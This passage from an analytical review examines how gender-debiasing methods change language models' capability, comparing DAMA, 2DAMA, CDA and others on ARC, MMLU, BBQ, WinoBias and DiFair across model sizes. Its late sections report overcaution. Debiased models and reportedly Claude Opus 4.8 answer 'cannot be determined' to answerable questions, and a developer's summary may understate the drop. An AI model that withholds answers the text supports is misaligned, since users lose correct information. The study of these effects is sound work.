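| 7B, ARC-Challenge | 5 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 7B, ARC-Easy | 19 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 30B, ARC-Challenge | 26 | 1.1 | 15% |
| 30B, ARC-Easy | 31 | 1.0 | 11% |
| 65B, ARC-Challenge | 47 | 1.96 | 49% |
| 65B, ARC-Easy | 147 | 4.7 | Any share |

The z of 4.7 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all eight ARC comparisons. The 65B model's loss on ARC-Challenge is borderline in an unpaired test, but would be significant in a paired test unless DAMA changed about half of all answers. The 30B model's losses are probably real if DAMA changed fewer than a tenth of the answers. The 13B model's losses are too small to show whether its performance really declined.

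Limisiewicz and colleagues ran DAMA on the 7B model with five random seeds. The model's ARC-Easy score had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across runs, so they count the 0.8-point loss as significant. But that standard deviation doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of questions, which has an unpaired standard error of 1.3 points. They report no seed variation for the larger models. Even if the standard deviation across seeds were ten times as large at 65B, or 2 points, the 6.2-point loss would be about three standard deviations.

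Larger models' higher starting accuracy explains little of their greater losses. On ARC-Easy, DAMA removed about 13% of the 65B model's advantage over guessing and 2% of the 7B model's.

On OpenBookQA, the 65B model lost 2.4 points, the 7B and 30B models lost 1.0 each, and the 13B model gained 0.8. The test has only 500 questions, so these changes could be due to chance. MMLU is larger and therefore more informative. The 30B model's MMLU score rose from 55.7% to 56.1%, and if DAMA changed 10% of its answers, that result would rule out a loss of even 0.1 points. The 30B model's ARC losses may therefore reflect how it ranks answer texts more than lost knowledge. Limisiewicz and colleagues could not run MMLU on the 65B model because of hardware limits, although a second large test would have been most useful for that model.

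Before DAMA, LLaMA 30B has a worse perplexity than LLaMA 13B, and LLaMA 65B has a slightly lower ARC-Challenge score than LLaMA 13B. Larger models in a family normally do better on both, so a problem in the test setup may have worsened their scores. Since the same setup produced the scores before and after DAMA, part of any such error should cancel out when the two are compared. Limisiewicz and colleagues have released their code and models, so other researchers could rerun the comparison and save the answers to each question.

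### The larger models got a stronger edit

DAMA deleted a much larger share of the big models' dimensions:

| Model | Layers edited | Directions deleted per layer | Share of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 9 of 32 | 256 of 4,096 | 6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 11 of 40 | 512 of 5,120 | 10% |
| LLaMA 30B | 17 of 60 | 1,024 of 6,656 | 15% |
| LLaMA 65B | 20 of 80 | 2,048 of 8,192 | 25% |

Across all layers, the 65B model lost about 18 times as many directions as the 7B model. ARC losses rise almost in step with the share of directions deleted, so the 65B model's losses could come from the edit settings rather than the model's size. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose those settings with what they call a coarse search, and deleting fewer directions might have preserved the 65B model's ARC scores.

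The stronger edit did not reduce bias more, at least in the pronoun test. The stereotype coefficient fell by essentially 100% at 7B, 45% at 13B, 60% at 30B and only 26% at 65B. The 65B model also lost the most reasoning ability, so the largest loss came with the smallest improvement in pronoun predictions.

Other bias tests give different estimates of how weak the debiasing was. The StereoSet stereotype score fell by 2.4 to 2.8 points in all four models. On WinoBias, the accuracy gap shrank by 8.5 points at 65B, about as much as at 7B (8.8) and more than at 13B (4.6). By these measures, the 65B model lost more capability than the 7B model for roughly the same reduction in bias.

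However, the share of dimensions deleted can't explain the perplexity results, because the 7B model had the smallest share deleted but the largest rise in perplexity.

### The same method on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Two newer models of the same size can respond very differently to the same method. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz and colleagues applied DAMA and two successors to Llama 2 and Llama 3. DAMA with LEACE uses the LEACE projection, which removes the need to choose the number of directions in advance. 2DAMA adds a rule that preserves directions that encode factual gender.

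The paper's results table seems to have the two ARC columns swapped. It lists Llama 2 7B at 70.2% on the Challenge set and 42.5% on the Easy set, whereas LLaMA 7B scored 42.2% on Challenge and 69.1% on Easy. The earlier preprint by Limisiewicz and colleagues and the conference version label the columns the same way. The table below switches the columns back and shows changes from each base model.

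| Model | Method | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 21.28 | 70.2% | 42.5% |
| | DAMA | +1.1% | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | +11.9% | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| | 2DAMA | +11.2% | −2.7 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Base | 19.68 | 72.6% | 46.8% |
| | DAMA | −3.8% | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | −0.1% | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| | 2DAMA | +1.1% | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Base | – | 67.1% | 39.9% |
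| | DAMA | – | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | – | −4.1 | −0.1 |
| | 2DAMA | – | −3.6 | −2.0 |

DAMA raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B by 1.1%, about a tenth of its effect on the original LLaMA 7B. The two models have the same number of parameters, and both edits deleted 256 directions from nine layers. Yet their perplexity increases differ by more than those of LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B. The edit worked less well on Llama 2, lowering the stereotype coefficient only from 0.234 to 0.144, which may partly explain the smaller increase.

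Whether Llama 2 13B lost less than Llama 2 7B depends on the method. With 2DAMA, the larger model's perplexity rose less and its ARC-Easy score fell less. With DAMA, the larger model lost more on both parts of ARC. The two models' ARC losses differ by at most about two points, which is well within sampling error.

Llama 3 8B lost the most on ARC-Easy, at 4.1 and 3.6 points, and both losses are significant even in an unpaired test (z of 3.0 and 2.6). Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that they edited too many of its layers. The bias results fit this explanation, since 2DAMA cut Llama 3's WinoBias gap by 18.1 points, compared with 10.7 for Llama 2 7B and 8.0 for Llama 2 13B.

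The Llama 3 baseline also looks wrong. Llama 3 8B is newer and stronger than Llama 2 7B but scores lower on both parts of ARC. Gu and colleagues list it at 60.2% on ARC-Challenge with the answer options hidden, 20 points above its score here. Solved examples in the prompt could explain some of that difference, but not why Llama 3 scored below Llama 2 in the same setup.

Limisiewicz and colleagues omit perplexity for Llama 3 because its vocabulary differs from Llama 2's. They could still have compared Llama 3 with its own debiased copy, which has the same vocabulary, and this could have helped settle whether larger models lose less.

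The 2DAMA paper concludes that debiasing does not significantly affect performance unrelated to gender. However, 2DAMA lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score from 35.5% to 34.0%. This drop is statistically significant on 14,042 questions (z of 2.6) and is a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing.

### Ten models with up to seven billion parameters

Chand and colleagues applied four debiasing methods to ten models and, contrary to the DAMA results, found that smaller models' language modelling scores (LMS) generally fell more. They think small models store language in more compact and intertwined representations, so any disturbance does more harm.

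Their main question was whether reducing one kind of bias makes others worse. Each method targeted gender, race, religion and profession in turn, giving 160 interventions, and they tested every result on all four kinds of bias. The methods were:

- **Logit steering**, which removes a bias direction from the activations of the second-to-last layer.
- **Activation patching**, which removes it from the last five layers.
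- **BiasEdit**, applied to the weights of the second-to-last layer.
- **Prompt debiasing**, which adds an instruction and examples of unbiased statements.

ICAT, which combines the language modeling score (LMS) with the stereotype score, improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases. It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests on other kinds of bias. Average LMS fell in seven of the ten models.

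These averages are weak evidence about gender debiasing, because only 40 of the 160 interventions targeted gender. They also include many interventions that did not reduce bias. Random changes would lower the stereotype score about half the time, but logit steering lowered it in 35% of runs, activation patching in 42.5% and prompting in 45%. Only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance, lowering the score in 72.5% of runs, and its effects varied most between models.

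The smaller and larger models also differ in ways other than size. Five models have between one and three billion parameters, and the other five have seven billion. Only the two Gemma models come from the same family and generation. In the OLMo and Llama pairs, the small and large models come from different generations. Only some of the ten models are chat models.

Activation patching also changes a larger share of a small model. Editing five layers changes 31% of the layers in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16, but only 16% in Llama 2 7B, which has 32. DAMA's settings, by contrast, deleted a larger share of the bigger models. In both studies, the models that were changed more heavily also lost more.

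Using LMS instead of ARC doesn't explain the disagreement. In the DAMA experiments, LMS fell by 2.1 points at 65B and by less than a point at the other sizes. Chand and colleagues tested models only up to 7B parameters, so both results could be right for the models they cover.

### An "alignment tax" in three models

In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) also argue that small models lose more capability. "Alignment tax" is a common term for the capability a model loses when developers make it safer or less biased. The researchers debiased GPT-2, Phi-2 (a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft) and Llama 2 7B, then tested truthfulness, knowledge and summarisation.

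They define "degradation" as the percentage of results that got worse, so a fall of 0.1 points counts as much as a fall of 40.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | Summarisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.77B) | 52.5% | 76.0% | 36.4% | 55.0% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 83.3% | 66.7% | 91.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 45.8% | 57.1% | 29.2% | 44.0% |

Korkmaz and colleagues report a correlation of −0.549 between model size and degradation. With only three models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 63% of the time. The middle-sized model, Phi-2, degraded most overall, so degradation did not fall steadily with size.

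For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, the paper reports a correlation of −0.995. Even that would not be significant with three models. It also doesn't match the paper's results by subject. Scores fell in 57% of subjects for GPT-2, 86% for Phi-2 and 54% for Llama 2, so Phi-2 is again the worst and the smallest and largest models differ little. GPT-2's score of 10.5% is close to guessing, so most of its changes are probably noise.

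Korkmaz and colleagues tested three models but used INLP and SentenceDebias only on GPT-2. SentenceDebias for gender made 94.9% of GPT-2's replies repetitive. They cite this as a sign that small models are fragile, but the method's effect on Llama 2 is unknown.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) for gender allows a fairer comparison, because they applied it to all three models:

| Measure | GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Llama 2 7B |
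|---|---|---|---|
| Overall MMLU-Pro accuracy | 10.5% → 10.6% | 24.6% → 22.8% | 19.6% → 19.2% |
| Truthfulness on TruthfulQA, graded by a model | 35.4 → 50.0 | 43.0 → 37.5 | 80.4 → 75.5 |
| Replies with faulty punctuation | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 6.9% |

The smallest model lost the least on MMLU-Pro, and the largest had by far the most punctuation errors. Llama 2 also had the largest drop in graded truthfulness for any method, from 80.4 to 39.5 after CDA for race. However, its answers overlapped more with the reference answers after the same debiasing, so whether it got worse on TruthfulQA depends on which score is used.

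Korkmaz and colleagues then introduce their own method, which trains a model to distinguish faithful, non-toxic summaries from bad ones. It improved the faithfulness of summaries by 0.018 for GPT-2, 0.195 for Phi-2 and 0.285 for Llama 2, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that it works better in larger models. But the method trains on 18,000 pairs of posts and summaries, so these gains could come from practice at summarising. A control with matched training but no debiasing would show how much of the larger models' extra gain comes from debiasing.

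### Comparing sizes at the same level of bias

Few experiments reduce bias to the same level in models of different sizes. Shrestha and Srinivasan did this with three masked models, removing more than 98% of the measured gender bias from each. The loss on ordinary text rose by about 11% to 14% for the largest model, BERT-large, but by less than 8% for DistilBERT and BERT-base. They also trained two Llama models towards real employment shares instead of an even gender split, and there the larger one lost less.

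This matching is necessary because the same treatment can debias models to different degrees. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) fine-tuned models of several sizes on the same gender-balanced text. In its test of occupational stereotypes, size seemed to affect both how much the bias fell and how far the models overcorrected.

Larger models may also have more bias to remove. *EuroGEST* (2025), a multilingual test of gender stereotypes, found stronger stereotypes in the larger models of each family, including five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The LLaMA models do not follow this pattern, since their stereotype coefficients peak at 13B and their StereoSet scores at 7B.

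*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) repeated its Gemma-2 9B experiments on the 2B version and suggests that targeted edits can remove gender bias without harming core abilities "regardless of scale". Two model sizes are weak evidence for that claim. The paper also warns that the 2B model recognizes demographic groups less accurately (80.8% for gender), which makes that model's bias results harder to interpret.

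Research on other kinds of training gives no reason to expect a simple link between model size and capability loss. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models forget during instruction tuning and preference training. It found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. The training objective, the data and the ability tested mattered more than size.

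A better experiment would debias models of several sizes from one family, using a range of debiasing strengths and several seeds per size, and compare how much capability they lose at the same bias score.

### What is known about deployed models

The latest commercial models are far more capable than LLaMA 65B, but public results do not show how much capability, if any, they lose when developers reduce gender bias. Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which differs in much more than its treatment of gender.

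Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports better mathematical and scientific reasoning than in Opus 4.8, with comparable results on bias. Reasoning can therefore improve from one model to the next without bias getting worse, but this comparison doesn't show whether Opus 5 would reason better still if Anthropic had done nothing about bias.

Bias test results for Claude Opus 4.8 may be a warning sign. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that accuracy on the answerable questions of a standard bias test, apparently BBQ, fell from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent Claude versions. Opus 4.8's bias scores stayed close to zero. When the model got an answerable question wrong, it almost always replied that the answer could not be determined.

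Too much caution about stereotypes would produce this pattern, but other changes between versions could also have caused it, such as a general tendency to express more doubt. The 16-point drop is larger than any ARC loss from DAMA, though it may be limited to questions that resemble bias tests.

A drop like this is easy to miss in a summary of safety results. In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the model generally does as well as or better than Opus 4.7 in several areas, including bias. In the BBQ section of the card from June 2026, Anthropic describes the bias results as similar to those of earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic calls the overall safety results "mixed" compared with Mythos 5.

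Newer models may not treat men and women more equally. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) compared text about women and men from four generations of OpenAI models. An automatic classifier rated GPT-2's text about women as very slightly less toxic than its text about men, but rated GPT-5's text about women as more toxic, by 0.54 standard deviations. By another measure, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-5 portrayed women more positively than men, while GPT-4 portrayed men more positively.

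A developer could directly measure any loss of capability by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the final training stage includes examples meant to reduce gender bias. Outside researchers can't do this with closed models, but they could with large models that have downloadable weights.

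## Do standard tests miss abilities that depend on gender?

Standard tests such as ARC and GLUE miss these abilities because few of their questions depend on gender. Debiasing can remove much of a model's ability to use the gender stated in a text while barely changing its scores on these tests. This loss makes the model less capable whenever the text or an established fact determines the right answer. When neither does, debiasing should weaken the model's preference for one gender.

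### Few test questions depend on gender

In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) argue that benchmark averages understate the effect of debiasing. A change aimed at gender should mostly affect sentences with words such as "she", "man" or "nurse". If few test items contain such words, a loss on those items has little effect on the average.

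Losing abilities that depend on gender would barely change a model's ARC score. Acmite's router matched only 0.96% of the questions in ARC-Challenge and GSM8K to a gender stereotype. If 1% of ARC-Challenge questions depended on gender and a debiased model got all 12 of them wrong, its score would fall by at most one point. Ordinary changes in its answers to other questions could easily hide that loss.

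Kaneko and colleagues tested the argument on BERT-base and the nine GLUE tasks. They applied three debiasing methods during fine-tuning: CDA, dropout and "context debiasing", which removes the gender component from the vectors of occupation words. They used word lists to find the test items containing female, male or occupation words. The table shows the change in score from debiasing, averaged over the nine tasks.

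| Method | All items | Items with a female word | Items with an occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| Dropout | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Context debiasing | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

In all 27 combinations of method and task, the result was worse on items with a female word than on the whole test. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, CDA reduced the number of correct answers by a net 54 out of 9,832. About 31 of those were among the 3,467 items with a female word, so about a third of the items accounted for more than half of the loss.

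Kaneko and colleagues also varied the share of training examples with swapped gender from 0 to 100%. The loss on the gendered items grew with that share, but the loss on MNLI as a whole rose and fell without a clear trend.

The pattern is consistent, but the extra loss averages at most 0.6 points. The word search may also have matched letters inside longer words. It found a male word in 90% of MNLI items and in all 71 items of another task, which suggests it counted the "he" in "the". The female group could likewise include items where "her" appears only inside "there" or "other". If so, the loss on sentences that mention women may be larger than these figures show.

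### Can a debiased model still use stated gender?

A sentence can contain a gendered word without testing knowledge of gender. *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tests this knowledge more directly, using 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word hidden. The context reveals the hidden word's gender in 984 "gender-specific" sentences but not in the other 1,522.

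For each sentence, they take the model's most probable masculine word and most probable feminine word, with probabilities p_m and p_f. Three scores follow:

- **Gender-specific score (GSS):** the average of |p_m − p_f| on the gender-specific sentences.
- **Gender-neutral score (GNS):** 1 minus the average of |p_m − p_f| on the neutral sentences.
- **Gender invariance score (GIS):** 2 × GSS × GNS / (GSS + GNS).

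A model that ignores gender altogether has a perfect GNS but a GSS of zero, so its GIS is also zero. A human annotator scored a GIS of 93.85%. The table gives results for BERT-base in percent. The last column shows how often the model's first choice for a gender-specific sentence was a gendered word of either gender.

| Method | GSS | GNS | GIS | First choice is gendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 | 80.0 |
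| Dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| Context debiasing | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 76.5 |
| CDA | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 | 71.1 |
| ADELE (CDA with small added modules) | 34.3 | 80.2 | 48.1 | 76.5 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 | 63.0 |

Auto-Debias searches for prompts where the model's predictions for men and women differ most, then trains the model to even them out. Zakizadeh and colleagues note that the method does not harm performance on GLUE. But it cut BERT's gender-specific score by three quarters, a loss that researchers relying on GLUE would have missed.

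The main results cover 15 combinations of model and method across five models. Only three combinations improved GIS, all with dropout and each by less than two points. Dropout was also unpredictable, since it cut BERT-large's GSS from 64.8 to 19.7.

Zakizadeh and colleagues conclude that debiased models still find suitable words but give them too little probability. This fits the CDA result, where BERT still had a gendered word among its top ten choices in 97% of the sentences. But some methods damage word choice too. After ADELE, RoBERTa-base, a similar masked model, ranked a gendered word first in only 16% of sentences, down from 80%.

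GSS uses the absolute difference between the two probabilities, so a model that strongly favors the wrong gender scores as well as one that favors the right gender by the same margin.

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) does test whether a model predicts the correct gender. Veloso and Schütze found the 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to gender predictions based on stereotypes and set their activations to zero. Before the change, the model gave the expected answer to every factual prompt, such as "she" for "The woman is nice, isn't". Afterward, it preferred the opposite gender on 5.5% of these prompts and a third option on 5.0%.

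StereoSet showed little sign of this. The average probability of the stereotyped word fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, and the average for the anti-stereotyped word rose from 26.3% to 27.6%. Neither change was significant, and both would look like slight improvements on a bias test.

Models seem to use many of the same internal connections to infer gender from a stereotype as from a pronoun. For each task, Veloso and Schütze looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connections, that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In Llama, the circuit for the stereotype task fully reproduced the model's performance on the pronoun task.

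### How much factual gender DAMA removes

In the pronoun regression by Limisiewicz and colleagues, DAMA reduces the coefficients for both stereotypes (a_s) and factual gender (a_f). For a given stereotype rating, a word that is male by definition widened LLaMA 7B's gap in favour of "he" by 32 percentage points before DAMA and by 4 points afterwards.

The table shows how much of each coefficient remained after debiasing. An ideal method would keep 0% of the stereotype coefficient and 100% of the factual one.

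| Model | Method | Stereotype coefficient kept | Factual coefficient kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | DAMA | about 0% | 12% |
| LLaMA 7B | LoRA | 61% | 82% |
| LLaMA 13B | DAMA | 55% | 63% |
| LLaMA 30B | DAMA | 40% | 50% |
| LLaMA 65B | DAMA | 74% | 79% |

At every model size, DAMA weakened the factual gender signal almost as much as the stereotype. LoRA was more selective, even though it harmed perplexity and ARC scores far more. A method's general capability scores are therefore a poor predictor of its effect on factual gender.

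Part of the fall in a_f may come from a lower probability for both pronouns rather than from lost knowledge. The regression uses raw probabilities, so if a model halves its probability for both "he" and "she", both coefficients halve. DAMA roughly halved both probabilities on the lifeguard prompt. But if it had done so on every prompt, LLaMA 7B would have kept half of its factual coefficient, and it kept only 12%. Evaluators could separate the two effects by also fitting the regression to P(he) / (P(he) + P(she)).

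### Erasing the stereotype and keeping the fact

2DAMA tries to delete only the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues extend LEACE to two signals, the stereotype Z_b and factual gender Z_f, and prove that deleting the first can leave the second untouched:

Cov(PX, Z_f) = Cov(X, Z_f)

Here X stands for the model's vectors and P is the LEACE edit for Z_b. The proof assumes that the signals are independent of each other given X, and that they correlate with X along perpendicular directions.

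Limisiewicz and colleagues consider the independence assumption unlikely to hold in a real model, and the shared circuits in *GKnow* support that doubt. In practice, 2DAMA therefore gives up the guarantee and decides direction by direction:

1. It runs prompts about 219 stereotyped professions, and the same prompts with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen", to collect examples of each signal.
2. It rescales the vectors so that every direction has the same variance.
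3. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into separate directions, to find those that correlate with either signal. Each direction i has a stereotype share b_i and a factual share f_i.
4. It keeps direction i if b_i < t × f_i and deletes it otherwise.

One sentence in the paper states the last rule the other way round, but the results fit the version given here. A higher threshold t preserves more factual gender information and more of the stereotype. The main experiments use t = 0.05, so the method keeps a direction only if its stereotype share is less than a twentieth of its factual share.

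Few directions meet that condition. In each edited layer of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA kept between 12 and 22 directions and deleted hundreds. The deletions removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

The next table compares the methods on the pronoun test, again as the share of each coefficient that remained.

| Model | Signal | DAMA | DAMA with LEACE | 2DAMA |
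|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| | Factual | 66% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 41% | 40% | 49% |
| | Factual | 50% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 26% | 32% | 53% |
| | Factual | 27% | 47% | 63% |

2DAMA preserved 5 to 16 points more of the factual coefficient than DAMA with LEACE. It also left 4 to 21 points more of the stereotype, so much of the gain came from weaker debiasing. The factual gain was clearly larger than the increase in stereotype only on Llama 2 13B. 2DAMA did better on WinoBias, where the two methods left almost the same gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences on all three models. By that measure, it preserved more factual gender without weakening the debiasing.

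**Translation.** A model that loses factual gender may call a female doctor "der Arzt" instead of "die Ärztin" in German. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2 13B, and tested it on WinoMT, which measures how accurately a model translates the gender of people in sentences like those in WinoBias. The table shows two gaps in F1 score, a measure of accuracy. The target for both is zero.

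| Language | Method | Stereotyped minus anti-stereotyped | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Base model | 30.5 | 3.7 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 1.00 | 22.1 | −10.1 |
| Czech | Base model | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 1.00 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Erasing gender information without protecting the factual part reduced reliance on stereotypes but made the model's results much less equal between men and women. Damaging factual gender information can therefore create a new bias. 2DAMA prevented this bias in German at the lower threshold but only reduced it in Czech. The higher threshold helped in Czech but overcorrected in German, making female forms more accurate than male ones.

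The loss in general translation quality also depended on the direction. On chrF, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, 2DAMA with t = 0.05 lost 3.3 points from English into German and 3.9 into Czech, but only 0.3 and 0.5 points from those languages into English. This pattern is consistent with damage to gender marking, but chrF covers every word, so the edit may also have made the model's German and Czech worse in other ways.

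### Questions whose text gives the answer

BBQ's disambiguated questions test whether a model's answer about a man or a woman matches the text it was given. The table shows how three methods changed accuracy on BBQ's gender questions and on ARC-Challenge in the comparison by Lan and colleagues.

| Model | Method | BBQ ambiguous | BBQ disambiguated | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | GenderAlign | −5.2 | −27.3 | −5.2 |
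| | BiasDPO | +3.3 | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| | BiasEdit | −25.4 | −15.0 | −23.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | GenderAlign | −6.9 | −1.5 | −4.1 |
| | BiasDPO | +2.5 | −3.0 | −5.9 |
| | BiasEdit | +0.1 | −0.5 | −24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GenderAlign | −39.8 | −41.9 | −7.5 |
| | BiasDPO | +5.3 | −0.2 | −7.3 |
| | BiasEdit | +1.4 | +1.1 | −2.2 |

A model can lose much more accuracy on BBQ than on ARC, or the reverse, so neither test can replace the other. Preference training on GenderAlign lowered Phi-4-mini's disambiguated accuracy on BBQ from 89.4% to 62.1%, a drop five times as large as its drop on ARC. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was almost six times as large as on ARC. ARC alone would have made the damage look moderate. In contrast, BiasEdit lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 24.7 points on ARC but hardly at all on BBQ.

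The two large losses probably have different causes. Phi-4-mini still correctly answered "unknown" to 87% of the ambiguous questions. It may have learned to give that answer too often, even when the text gives the answer. Llama's near-chance accuracy on both kinds of question suggests that it could no longer do the task. Counting its "unknown" answers would help to confirm this.

BiasDPO shows a milder form of the first pattern. It raised accuracy on ambiguous questions and lowered it on disambiguated ones in all three models, although the drop was negligible for Llama. More caution is intended on ambiguous questions but unwanted on disambiguated ones, so averaging the two accuracy scores would hide both effects.

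Many papers don't report accuracy on disambiguated questions, which would reveal this loss. For KnowBias, Pan and colleagues report a bias score on those questions but give accuracy only for COPA, OpenBookQA and ARC. A bias score can improve while accuracy falls. GenderAlign moved Phi-4-mini's disambiguated bias score from 1.18 to 0.77, closer to the target of zero, but accuracy fell by 27 points.

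### When the right answer treats groups differently

Some questions have different correct answers for men and women. For example, the US military draft applies only to men. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups the same.

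Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half of the questions in each set call for a distinction between groups and half call for equal treatment. Four sets are descriptive, with answers based on facts or law, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are normative and depend on values, such as whether an employer should try to recruit more people from one group. Two scores summarise the answers:

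DiffAware = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

Guessing gives one third on both. A model could raise DiffAware by always treating groups differently, and CtxtAware would expose this.

Wang and colleagues added four debiasing prompts from earlier work to three of the larger models they tested. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on the normative sets, but some factual answers changed too. For example, a prompt could change a model's correct answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation to an answer that neither men nor women were.

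A general knowledge test such as MMLU may not reveal this weakness. Among ten models, those with higher MMLU scores did better on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware. The results combine gender with race, religion and other categories, so they don't show how large the effect is for gender alone.

Models may still have the ability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. They had models decide whether a situation calls for treating groups differently before answering. This method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 cases, across ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and the four normative sets. If they are right, a debiasing prompt suppresses an ability that another prompt can recover, but users would still get the wrong answers while the debiasing prompt is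 in place.

Scores on both this test and BBQ depend on the prompt format. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, which differed only in how they listed the options and whether the answer came before the reasoning. For a typical model and topic, format explained 90% of the variation in DiffAware and 55% of the variation in the disambiguated BBQ bias score, and random sampling explained the rest. A fair comparison should therefore test the base and debiased models in the same several formats.

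### Which losses are costs?

| Test | Intended change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun regression | Smaller stereotype coefficient | Smaller factual coefficient |
| DiFair | Smaller gap in neutral sentences | Smaller gap in gender-specific sentences |
| BBQ | More "unknown" answers to ambiguous questions | Lower accuracy on disambiguated questions |
| Difference awareness | Fewer unwarranted distinctions | Wrong answers about facts or law |
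| WinoBias | Accuracy falls on stereotyped sentences and rises equally on the others | Lower average accuracy |

A lower score on the normative difference-awareness questions isn't clearly a loss or a gain. Someone who opposes affirmative action would see it as an improvement, so developers have to decide which values they want before they can count it as a loss.

WinoBias is the most disputed case. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell after DAMA, by 7.3 points for LLaMA 30B, because stereotypes had been helping the model. A simple calculation shows why this can't explain the fall. Suppose a model truly understands a share k of the sentences, follows the stereotype on a share s, and guesses between the two candidates on the rest. Its accuracy is then

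- k + s + (1 − k − s) / 2 on sentences that agree with the stereotype
- k + (1 − k − s) / 2 on sentences that go against it

The two groups are equally large, so the average accuracy is (1 + k) / 2, which does not depend on s. Relying on a stereotype raises accuracy on one group exactly as much as it lowers it on the other. A model that guessed instead of using stereotypes would keep the same average, so a lower average suggests a lower k.

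| Model | Change where the stereotype is right | Change where it is wrong | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | −6.2 | +2.6 | 18% → 15% |
| LLaMA 13B | −6.4 | −1.8 | 41% → 33% |
| LLaMA 30B | −12.0 | −2.7 | 42% → 27% |
| LLaMA 65B | −6.5 | +2.1 | 47% → 42% |

Real models don't divide sentences this cleanly, and changes of two or three points within one group could be due to chance. But the 30B model's average accuracy fell too much for chance to explain. By this estimate, DAMA made the 30B model rely less on stereotypes but also removed about a third of its ability to work out whom a pronoun refers to.
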